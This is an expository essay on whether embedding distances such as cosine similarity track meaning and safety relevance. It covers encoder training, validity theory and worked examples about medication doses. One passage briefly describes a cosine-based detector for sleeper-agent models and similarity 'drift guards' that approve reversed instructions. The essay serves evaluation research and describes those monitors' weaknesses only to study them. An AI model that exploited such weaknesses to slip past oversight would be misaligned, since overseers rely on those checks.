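# Do embedding distances measure what people find meaningful and safety-relevant in generated text?

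## What is an embedding distance, and how is it used to judge generated text?

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. It is produced by a neural network called an encoder, and it has the same length whether the text is a single word or a full page. The list is a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions, and an embedding distance is any measure of how far apart two texts lie in that space. Search engines use embedding distances to rank documents. Evaluators of language models use them to grade generated texts by comparing them with texts of known quality. They have thousands of texts to grade, and computing a distance costs almost nothing, while human readers are slow and expensive.

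Older automatic measures counted shared words. Embeddings were attractive because two sentences can mean the same thing with hardly a word in common. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, place embedding-based scores between word-overlap measures and two later approaches, which train a network on human ratings or ask a large language model for a grade.

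### How an encoder makes an embedding

*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a current encoder from Google, and most others work similarly. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then computes one vector for each token, taking the tokens on both sides into account. The encoder averages these vectors (mean pooling) and multiplies the average by a matrix of learned weights to produce the final vector, which has 3,072 numbers in Google's encoder. Small encoders output far fewer numbers, such as 384 for the popular open model all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

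When a text's embedding is the average of its token vectors, each token in a 200-token text contributes 1/200 of the average. Changing one token can have a larger effect than this, because it also alters the vectors of neighbouring tokens. But the averaging step weights all tokens equally, even those where a mistake would be dangerous.

Encoders process each text separately for speed. BERT, then a leading language model for this kind of task, had to read two sentences together to compare them. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs of BERT, or 65 hours, while the same search took about five seconds with one embedding per sentence. However, because the encoder reads each text alone, it cannot compare two texts word by word as BERT could.

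### Contrastive training

A language model that has had only general training makes poor embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych found that averaging BERT's outputs gave worse results on similarity tests than averaging much older word vectors. Developers therefore train the encoder further, on pairs of texts that belong together. This contrastive training pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes the embeddings of texts from different pairs apart (González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak, 2025, *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*).

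In their experiments each training step takes 64 pairs. For a given text a, its own partner p is the right answer and the partners of the other 63 texts are wrong ones. Training adjusts the network so as to lower this loss:

loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(a, pⱼ)/τ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity (defined in the next part), the sum runs over all 64 candidates, and τ is a small constant called the temperature, which they set to 0.05. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right partner. If there were only two candidates, with a cosine of 0.8 for the right one and 0.6 for the wrong one, the fraction would be e¹⁶/(e¹⁶ + e¹²), or 0.98, and the loss would be close to zero. If both cosines were 0.8, the fraction would drop to 0.5 and the training would push the wrong candidate away. Many developers add "hard negatives" to make the task harder. Lee, Chen and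 colleagues (2025), in *Gemini Embedding*, used a language model to find passages that resemble the right one but do not answer the query.

The resulting distances depend heavily on which texts the developers paired. Lee and colleagues started with titles and passages from a billion-scale web corpus. Other developers paired questions with their answers, or the abstracts of papers that cite one another. González-Márquez and colleagues paired two snippets of the same abstract. *Neurograf v1* (2026) paired texts that derive from the same source to train its Romanian models.

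*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the loss above, proves that the optimal score for a pair is proportional to p(x | c)/p(x), the probability of text x as the partner of text c divided by the probability of x in general. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) gives the same result in logarithmic form. Up to an offset, the dot product of two contrastive embeddings approximates the logarithm of how many times more often the two items occur together than chance would predict. Closeness therefore reflects whatever the training pairs had in common. For example, if an encoder learned from pairs of snippets from the same document, a paragraph of a web page that recommends a drug and the next paragraph, which warns against it, form as valid a training pair as any other.

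Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, points out that a model can place paraphrases close together but fail to place a question close to its correct long answer, because the two are worded so differently. In his comparison, encoders built for sentence similarity did well on similarity benchmarks but poorly at retrieving documents.

### Cosine and Euclidean distance

Let u and v be two embeddings. Their dot product, u · v, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the length of a vector, ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The usual measures are:

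cosine similarity: cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

cosine distance: 1 − cos(u, v)

Euclidean distance: ‖u − v‖ = √ Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the vectors' endpoints.

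The vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (8, 6) show how cosine similarity and Euclidean distance differ. The first two have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The first and third have a dot product of 48 and lengths of 5 and 10, so their cosine is also 48/50 = 0.96. The Euclidean distance, however, is √(1 + 1) = 1.41 for the first pair and √(25 + 4) = 5.39 for the second. The cosines match because (8, 6) is (4, 3) at twice the length, and cosine ignores length.

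Whether it ought to is a matter of dispute, since, as You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, argues, length can carry information of its own. With many encoders the question does not arise, because they output vectors of length one. You lists OpenAI's and Google's text embeddings among these as of April 2025, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) adds several of the contrastive encoders in its comparison. For such vectors the two measures carry the same information. Expanding the square gives

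‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(u, v) = 2(1 − cos(u, v)).

The squared Euclidean distance is therefore twice the cosine distance, so both rank pairs in the same order from nearest to farthest. The first two vectors of the example, scaled to length one, are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.96, and their squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2(1 − 0.96). The order of the pairs is also safer to rely on than the distance itself, because typical cosine values differ between encoders, as *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) documents.

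### Scores for tokens and for whole collections

The most common arrangement is one vector per text, but *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), introduced for translations and image captions, compares individual tokens without averaging their vectors. It finds the most similar token in the candidate, by cosine, for each token in the reference text, and the mean of these best similarities is the recall. The same procedure in the other direction gives the precision, and the usual score, F1, combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). An evaluator can give rare words more weight than common ones. Matching by vectors is meant to avoid mistakes that word-matching metrics make. For example, given the reference "people like foreign cars", two older word-matching metrics prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and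 colleagues also offer a rescaled version, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences. Rescaling spreads the scores out without changing the order of the candidates. If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.94 would become 0.60.

MAUVE (Pillutla et al., 2021) compares one collection of texts with another and needs no reference answer for any single text. It uses a sample of human writing and a sample of machine writing, with 5,000 continuations per model in the original experiments. An encoder embeds every text, a clustering algorithm sorts all the embeddings into groups, and counting the texts in each group gives one histogram for people and one for the machine. The histograms can differ because the machine produces text that people rarely write, such as endless repetition, or because it fails to produce kinds of text that people do write. MAUVE measures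 both errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. That divergence becomes infinite when a group is empty in one histogram but not in the other, so MAUVE compares each histogram with a mixture of the two. Varying the proportions of the mixture produces a curve, and the area under it is the score, which lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only when the two distributions are identical. Because the score describes the whole collection, a single dangerous text among 5,000 harmless ones would barely change it.

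### Four uses

Evaluators most often compare a model's answer with a reference, a correct answer written in advance, and use the cosine similarity between the two answers' embeddings as a grade. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes this as a recent way of measuring whether language models, including those that first look up documents, answer correctly. Lan and colleagues note that a handful of reference answers cannot cover all the good ones, so a correct answer of an unexpected kind may get a lower grade.

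A second use is to check that a rewrite kept its meaning. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), a study of English texts by Japanese learners, compared 3,830 originals with corrected versions. It reported that 78% of the idiomatic revisions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the original, and took the scarcity of low scores as a sign that the meaning had survived. Software also makes this comparison automatically. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a "drift guard" meant to decide whether a rewritten instruction was still the same instruction, and found similar checks with preset thresholds in widely used packages.

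Evaluators also compare a response with its source, such as a summary with the original article or an answer with the passage the model drew it from. This saves the work of writing a reference, but the two texts have different roles. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes similarity, where both texts have equal standing, from relevance, where one text answers or supports the other. The embedding of a faithful one-line answer may lie at some distance from that of its source page just because the answer says much less.

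The fourth use is the closest to safety. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) studies a method that embeds many responses that people have labelled safe, averages the embeddings into a "safe prototype", and scores each new response by its cosine with that average. A recent detector for sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, raises an alarm when one minus this cosine is high. The method seems to need no unsafe examples, which is useful when such examples are sensitive or hard to collect.

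### The statistics that test a distance

Researchers test how well a distance works by comparing it with human judgements or known labels, and almost every study uses the same few statistics.

Rank correlation is the natural choice when people have given graded ratings. Suppose that readers rate the similarity of four pairs of sentences at 1, 2, 4 and 5, and that the cosines of these pairs are 0.70, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.90. The cosines put the two middle pairs in the wrong order. Spearman's formula, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items, gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Adding 0.05 to every cosine would not change this result, because only the order counts. Reimers and Gurevych used this measure and found an average correlation with human ratings of 0.55 for averaged embeddings from plain BERT and 0.75 for the smaller of their own BERT-based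 models.

For yes-or-no labels, the usual statistic is the AUC (also written ROC-AUC or AUROC). If two unsafe responses lie at distances of 0.40 and 0.20 from the safe prototype, and three safe ones lie at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, there are six pairs of one unsafe and one safe response. The unsafe response is farther away in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the cases backwards.

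A working check also needs a threshold, and a good AUC does not guarantee a good one. If the check accepts every response at a distance below 0.25, it accepts one of the two unsafe responses, a false-safe rate of 50%, and rejects one of the three safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Moving the threshold to lower one rate can raise the other. Kadadekar therefore chooses the threshold that accepts 5% of the unsafe responses in a validation set, then counts how many safe responses are accepted. Frias uses balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct decisions in the two classes. Here it is (50% + 67%)/2, or 58%, compared with 50% for a check that accepts everything.

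Evaluations of generated text often use two other kinds of model alongside embedding distances, as alternatives or as a second check. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two statements and classifies the first as entailing the second, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. "The patient received 5 mg of morphine" entails "The patient received morphine", contradicts "The patient received no drugs" and is neutral towards "The patient slept well". Entailment may hold in only one direction. "The patient received morphine" does not entail the sentence with the dose, because it does not say how much the patient received. Testing whether two sentences mean the same thing therefore requires running the model in both directions, as *LexFlip* (2026) does with pairs of legal sentences.

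An LLM judge is a language model given a grading task in ordinary language. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) instructs its judge to decide whether each candidate text preserves the meaning of a source, considering only the relation between the two and not outside knowledge. A judge that works properly would answer no if the source had "5 mg" and the candidate had "5 g", and it can also explain its answer, whereas a cosine provides only a number.

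### What the distance has to stand for

A hospital instruction might read, "Give 5 mg of morphine by mouth every four hours". One rewrite drops a single letter: "Give 5 g of morphine by mouth every four hours". Another rewrite, "The patient should take morphine orally, five milligrams at a time, at four-hour intervals", changes most of the words but not the treatment.

An evaluator who reports the distance between such texts usually wants it to stand for either human interpretability or safety salience. Human interpretability is whether people can understand a text, or whether they can see and name the difference behind a score. People can understand all three sentences, and anyone who compares the first two can point to the missing letter. But someone who has only the distance, say 0.02, cannot tell from it that a unit, or anything else in particular, has changed. Safety salience is how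 much a difference matters to a competent person judging possible harm. A nurse would see the missing letter as a thousandfold overdose and the rewording as harmless. Frias likewise counts changes of quantity or unit among the operationally dangerous ones.

The two properties do not always occur together. A patient at home might notice that "mg" has become "g" without realizing that the change matters. A third rewrite, in a pharmacist's Latin abbreviations, could keep the dose exactly right but be unreadable to the same patient. A distance that measured safety salience would have to be large for the changed unit and small for the plain rewording. To measure interpretability as well, it would have to reflect the patient's inability to read the abbreviations, even though a pharmacist would find the dose unchanged.

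## What would make a distance a valid stand-in for human judgement?

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they give people a test and treat the score as a measure of the hidden quality. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers postulate and expect test scores to reflect. A score has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading it as a measure of the construct. Safety salience and human interpretability are also constructs, and an embedding distance serves as the test score.

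### Evidence that a score measures its construct

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This figure and the conditions of the experiment are enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. Further imagined studies find that the test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlations with class and career aims make ambition an unlikely explanation.

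If evaluators of generated text only want to predict which rewrites an editor will reject, they can check whether an embedding distance predicts those rejections. If they report that the distance measures change in meaning, they have to rule out the other things it might measure, such as length, topic or vocabulary.

A measure can turn out to be better than the human judgement used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first judged by touch. Mercury columns matched touch well enough to be interesting, but observers also agreed with one another when they read the column, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The thermometer eventually replaced touch. A distance that differs from human ratings is therefore not necessarily wrong, but preferring it would require regularities of its own, such as predicting actual dosing errors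 better than the raters do.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out a procedure for testing two kinds of validity. Convergent validity means that independent methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not correlate too highly with measures of other traits. Every score reflects the method as well as the trait, so researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations.

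One of their examples comes from a study of schoolchildren in the 1930s. Other pupils rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same two traits. The pupils' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word test's measure of courtesy. The word test was unreliable, which lowers the second correlation, but the standard correction for unreliability raises it only to about 0.27. The ratings apparently reflected a general impression of each child more than courtesy in particular.

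Campbell and Fiske set four criteria. First, two methods' measures of the same trait should agree clearly more than expected by chance. Second, they should agree more closely than either does with the other method's measure of a different trait. Third, they should agree more closely than measures of different traits made by the same method. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

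Suppose cosine similarity correlates at 0.6 with people's ratings of agreement in meaning, which meets the first requirement. If it also correlates at 0.8 with their ratings of shared topic, it fails the second. It fails the third if evaluators use the same cosine to measure meaning in one study and topic in another, because the two measures are then identical and correlate perfectly.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this framework to computational systems. One of its cases is software that American healthcare providers used to find the patients who most needed extra care. The software used the predicted cost of care as a proxy for need. Cost rises with both need and access to care, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In the model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for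 the programme were Black. The proxy failed a discriminant test because it carried information about race that need could not explain.

Jacobs and Wallach also point out that using any proxy means assuming something about how it relates to the construct. Someone who uses income to measure socioeconomic status, without further adjustment, assumes that the two are equal. Similarly, an evaluator who grades answers by cosine assumes that a cosine of 0.9 always indicates more agreement in meaning than a cosine of 0.8. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, supported by accumulating evidence, and warn against checking a measure only against others that nobody has validated. Two encoders may agree because their developers trained them on similar web pages, just as two crime-risk scores may agree simply because both count arrests.

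AI evaluators have made little use of these tools, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that they have paid limited attention to construct validity. The tools also apply to alternatives to embedding distances, such as LLM judges, whose grades are also proxies for human judgement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines LLM judges using Jacobs and Wallach's framework.

### The Proxy Presumption

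In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) name the habit of treating a geometric property of embeddings, usually cosine, as a direct measure of a social concept such as novelty, creativity or bias. They describe a text as resulting from the construct researchers want to measure, c, and nuisance attributes, z, such as topic, style and length. An encoder compresses both into one embedding.

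Li and colleagues show that a problem would remain even if an ideal encoder kept c and z in separate blocks of numbers. The cosine of two such embeddings is

cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) = (cᵢ · cⱼ + zᵢ · zⱼ) / (√(‖cᵢ‖² + ‖zᵢ‖²) √(‖cⱼ‖² + ‖zⱼ‖²)).

If the nuisance block is much longer than the construct block, it dominates the result. For example, if the construct block has length 1 and the nuisance block has length 5, the denominator of the cosine is 1 + 25 = 26. When two instructions have opposite meanings but the same style, their construct blocks point in opposite directions and contribute −1, while their identical nuisance blocks contribute 25, so the cosine is 24/26, or 0.92. When two instructions have the same meaning but different styles, the construct blocks contribute 1 and the nuisance blocks perhaps 15, so the cosine is 16/26, or 0.62. The contradiction is therefore closer than the paraphrase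 by cosine, and also by Euclidean distance, where the squared distances are 4 for the contradiction and 20 for the paraphrase.

Real encoders do not keep the blocks separate, and Li and colleagues argue that training on plain text alone cannot make them do so. Their proof assumes that the hidden factors all follow the same bell-shaped distribution. Under that assumption, one can rotate the axes so that each mixes c with z, and define a process that generates exactly the same texts from the mixed factors. No amount of text is therefore enough to identify the real axes. The proof applies less strongly to today's encoders, because contrastive training adds information that plain text lacks. But the usual training pairs do not indicate which differences are dangerous.

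Li and colleagues also don't expect larger models to solve the problem. A more faithful encoder preserves more of everything in the text, including the nuisance attributes, and the cosine still adds them all together. By this argument, scale doesn't guarantee a solution, but a particular new encoder might still happen to give more weight to the right features, and only testing can show whether it does.

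To see how often researchers do such testing, Li and colleagues coded 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose computational metrics for abstract social concepts. All 17 defined their construct at least partly, and 11 gave full evidence that their measure was stable. Only one fully established convergent validity against an independent measure. None fully established discriminant validity, although 11 gave partial evidence of it. The sample is small and apparently no second coder independently coded the papers, so the exact counts matter less than the gap between the evidence for stability and the evidence for discriminant validity.

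Li and colleagues also tried two of their own tests on comments that people had labelled for emotion. They trained a score for gratitude on sentence embeddings and varied the encoder, the pooling and the punctuation. The eight versions agreed well, with an intraclass correlation (a standard measure of agreement) of 0.85. Features that stood for topic explained 78% of the variation in the score, but this figure is hard to interpret because the features were built from word counts, and a count of the word "thanks" is evidence of gratitude as much as of topic. Adding the score to the nuisance features raised the AUC from 0.966 to 0.983, so the score held some information that those features lacked. However, it classified a sarcastic "thank you", followed by an insult, as gratitude, apparently because of the words of thanks.

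### Is there one human similarity to match?

Convergent evidence requires a specific human judgement to compare the distance with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that the word "similar" does not specify one on its own. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) sets out his reasoning. Any two things share an unlimited number of properties and differ in an unlimited number of others, so counting shared properties cannot determine how similar they are unless something selects which properties count. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, a listener learns little until she adds that both are keen chess players, and once she has, the word "similar" adds nothing. Goodman compared similarity to motion, which also makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. He still granted that similarity has "its place and its uses", in a passage reprinted on the blog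 Evolving Thoughts.

Medin and colleagues take the criticism seriously but still defend the concept of similarity, because they think the respects in which people compare things vary systematically. They cite an experiment by Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar in the context of pets than without a context, and a finding that novices sort physics problems by surface features while experts sort them by underlying principles. A nurse and a layperson who compare two drug instructions may differ in the same way. Such judgements are predictable, but only to someone who knows the context and who is judging.

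Psychologists had already built formal models of this variation. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each object as a set of features rather than as a point in space. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β depend on the task. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β.

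We can describe "The patient received morphine" by two features, the patient and the drug, and "The patient received 5 mg of morphine by mouth" by the same two plus the dose and the route. If each feature counts as 1, and θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the short statement to the long one is 2 − 0 − 0.4 = 1.6, but the similarity of the long one to the short one is 2 − 1.6 − 0 = 0.4. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions.

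Tversky found such asymmetries in people. He asked 69 students which of two sentences they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order reversed between the groups. The average rating was reliably higher when the less prominent country came first. In a test with briefly flashed letters, people mistook a letter for one that contained it, such as F for E, 17.1% of the time, and made the reverse mistake 12.4% of the time. These differences are modest, and Tversky accepts symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings.

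Tversky's results on context are harder to reconcile with a fixed distance. When students chose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% Hungary, because the new set of alternatives made different features relevant. The wording of the question also mattered. When one group chose the more similar pair of countries, 67% picked West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group chose the more different pair, 70% also picked the two Germanys. Tversky's explanation is that people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity than when judging difference, and that the better-known pair had more shared and distinctive features.

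Other psychologists answered that geometric models could explain at least the asymmetries. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl kept objects as points in space but added terms for the density of points around each object, δ: d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + αδ(x) + βδ(y). If α and β differ, the result depends on the order of x and y. In 1991 Robert Nosofsky argued that many asymmetries come from the individual items rather than from the relation between them. In the model he discussed, judged proximity is F(s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j)), where F is an increasing function, s is a symmetric similarity, and r and c are biases towards single items, such as well-known countries. These replies are good reasons not to reject geometric models because of Tversky's data. They give weaker support for using a raw cosine, because both models explain the judgements by adding terms to a symmetric distance or similarity, and a raw cosine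 has no such terms.

Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, tested whether supplying the context would bring embeddings closer to people. They collected ratings from 1 to 5 for all 45 pairs among ten animals and for all 45 pairs among ten vehicles. They then trained one set of word embeddings on about 70 million words of Wikipedia articles on nature and another on about 50 million words on transport, and compared the two with general models that had seen far more text. The correlations with the human ratings were:

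| Training text | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Nature articles | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Transport articles | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| All of English Wikipedia | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Web text, 42 billion words | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Each specialised set of embeddings did best in its own domain, even though the largest general model had trained on several hundred times as much text. Iordan and colleagues also tried keeping the general embeddings but computing the distance from features relevant to the context. This improved the match with human judgements, but the specialised embeddings still did better. Doing the same with the specialised embeddings gave the best results, which reached more than 90% of the maximum that agreement between raters allowed.

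The study concerns single words, and part of the gain may arise simply because some meanings are rare in some kinds of text. Nature articles, for example, rarely use the financial meaning of "bear". Encoders for whole texts can often determine a word's meaning from its sentence. But the sentence doesn't show why somebody is comparing it with another one, so the general point about context still applies to these encoders.

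In ordinary semantic textual similarity, raters score how close two sentences are in meaning and have to choose for themselves what counts. In conditional semantic textual similarity (C-STS), a task that computational linguists introduced in 2023, raters also receive a condition in plain language and score the similarity only in that respect. "Give 5 mg of morphine by mouth" and "Give 5 mg of morphine by injection" would score high on the condition "the amount of the drug" and low on "how the patient takes it". An encoder that processes each sentence without the condition gives the pair a single cosine similarity, which cannot be right for both conditions.

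### Why one distance cannot serve every purpose

These findings support a short argument about what a raw distance can measure.

1. How much a difference between two texts matters depends on the purpose for which somebody compares them.
2. A raw distance depends only on the two texts.
3. Some purposes rank the same pairs of texts in opposite orders.
4. Therefore no single raw distance ranks pairs correctly for every purpose.

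In the rewrites of the hospital instruction, the change from "5 mg" to "5 g" matters far more than the pharmacist's Latin abbreviations to a nurse who has to give the right amount. The abbreviations matter more to an editor checking whether patients can read the text, since "5 g" is as readable as "5 mg". The distance assigns one number to each rewrite, so it can match the nurse's ranking or the editor's but not both, and it matches neither if the two numbers are equal.

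The argument is valid, so an objector has to reject a premise. The second premise is true by definition of a *raw* distance, but one way around it is to use a distance that isn't raw. Some encoders accept an instruction along with the text, so the embeddings can change with the purpose. They may not change in the right way, but the distance is at least computed with the necessary information.

The third premise can be challenged in a different way. It requires only that purposes sometimes conflict, and if they rarely do, one distance might do well enough for all of them. Suppose that ratings for two purposes correlate at ρ. The best single score for both is the average of the two sets of ratings, put on the same scale. It correlates with each set at √((1 + ρ)/2), and no other score can exceed this value for both purposes at once. If ρ is 0.8, the maximum is 0.95, which leaves room for a good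 general-purpose distance. If the purposes are unrelated, it is 0.71, and if ρ is −0.5, it falls to 0.5. The argument is therefore strongest where purposes conflict, as they do when a tiny edit changes a dose or an unfamiliar wording leaves it intact, and it may hardly matter for sorting news articles by subject.

### A distance for one declared purpose

An evaluator can accept all of this and reply that one purpose is enough. A hospital might want to know only whether a rewritten instruction would lead a nurse to do the same thing as the original. That purpose specifies the respect in which the two instructions are compared, as Goodman asked, and removes the conflict between purposes. The argument doesn't rule out a distance that serves this purpose well.

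But declaring a purpose does not change the cosine, so the evaluator still needs evidence that the cosine tracks that purpose. The usual evidence is a correlation with human judgements, but even a high correlation can guarantee little, as a hypothetical test with 1,000 pairs of instructions shows. People who know the purpose label each pair "same" or "different", and a threshold on the distance sorts the pairs into the same two classes.

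| Kind of pair | Number | People | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 490 | same | same |
| Unrelated instructions | 490 | different | different |
| Dangerous reversals | 20 | different | same |

A reversal here is a pair such as "Give the drug" and "Withhold the drug". The distance agrees with people on 980 of the 1,000 pairs. To find the correlation, code "same" as 1 and "different" as 0. People call 490 pairs the same and 510 different, while the distance calls 510 the same and 490 different. The correlation is

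(490 × 490 − 0 × 20) / √(490 × 510 × 510 × 490) = 240,100 / 249,900 = 0.96.

With only two values, the rank correlation is identical. A report of a 0.96 correlation with human judgement would be accurate, even though the check would have passed every dangerous reversal.

The correlation also doesn't distinguish this check from a much safer one. If a second check caught all 20 reversals but wrongly classified 20 paraphrases as different, its correlation with people would also be 0.96. Because of its mistakes, someone would have to reread 20 harmless rewrites, but each of the first check's mistakes could harm a patient.

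The correlation also depends on the mix of pairs in the test, and it rises as the dangerous cases, the reversals, become rarer, even if the check keeps making the same kind of mistake. With 400 paraphrases, 400 unrelated pairs and 200 reversals, the same check would have a correlation of 400/600, or 0.67. With 499 paraphrases, 499 unrelated pairs and only two reversals, it would be above 0.99.

Li and colleagues argue that a measure needs further validation even when it correlates well with human labels, because a confounding variable could produce the whole correlation. Their example is a toxicity classifier that agrees with human labels because both flag African American English as toxic. In the invented test the confounder is topic. Paraphrases and reversals share a topic with their originals, and unrelated instructions do not, so "same topic" matches the output of the distance on all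 1,000 pairs. The distance therefore fails the test that Li and colleagues propose for incremental validity, since it does not improve a prediction of the human verdicts once topic is known. A program that recognised only the topic of an instruction would also score 0.96.

Stronger evidence would have to come from pairs where topic similarity and the human verdict disagree. The evaluator can report the error rate for reversals separately and compare reversals with paraphrases that have the same lexical overlap with the original, as Frias does in the matched-overlap audit. The human verdicts need checking too, since unreliable raters limit the correlation that even a perfect measure could reach. Twenty reversals are too few to certify a check for this purpose, because even if it caught all 20, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate would be about 14%. Lowering the limit to 1% would require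 catching about 300 reversals without a miss.

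## Does the distance number have a fixed meaning?

When an evaluator validates a distance for one purpose with one encoder, the result applies to another encoder only if a given cosine, such as 0.8, means the same in both. Usually it does not, largely because of how training sets the cosine values.

### The same predictions with different cosines

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that training does not determine the cosines at all in some recommender models. A recommender system gives every user and every item, such as a film, an embedding, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. Developers often treat the cosine between two items' embeddings as the items' similarity, although training never used that cosine.

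Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 for the first film and 1 for the second, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying each film's first number by 3 and dividing the user's first number by 3 changes the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Doing the same to the second numbers instead changes the films to (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. The cosine can therefore make the same two films look unrelated, very similar or nearly opposite without any change in the predictions.

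In general, let X be a table of users and the items they chose. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ comes close to X. The rows of XA are the users' embeddings and the rows of B are the items'. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ,

so the predictions stay the same while the item cosines change. Whether training permits this depends on the penalty that developers add to keep the model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

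(1) ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

(2) ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

In objective (1), A and B appear only as a product, so every choice of D gives the same objective value and the cosines are arbitrary. Objective (2) penalises the users' and the items' embeddings separately. In the example, the squared entries add up to 9 before the first stretch and about 21.4 after it, so the two versions would no longer give the same objective value. The solution of (2) is unique except for rotations, which do not affect cosines.

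Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which objective (1) predicted unseen data better than objective (2), so the model with arbitrary cosines can be the more accurate one. In an extreme case, with as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and three moderate rescalings produced very different patterns of item similarity. Even for objective (2), they leave open whether the unique cosines are the best ones semantically.

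Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) had already made the related point that word embeddings' scores on cosine-based tests can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested the idea on two small image classifiers. He multiplied the vectors in a hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, which left every prediction unchanged. The cosines changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. The overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72 in both networks, measured as shared neighbours divided by all distinct ones. With lists of ten, this means about eight neighbours stayed the same,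 so fewer changed than the 28% Cain reports.

All this concerns training, which can produce any one of many equivalent models. A released encoder is fixed, so it always gives the same two texts the same cosine similarity.

### Training on the unit sphere

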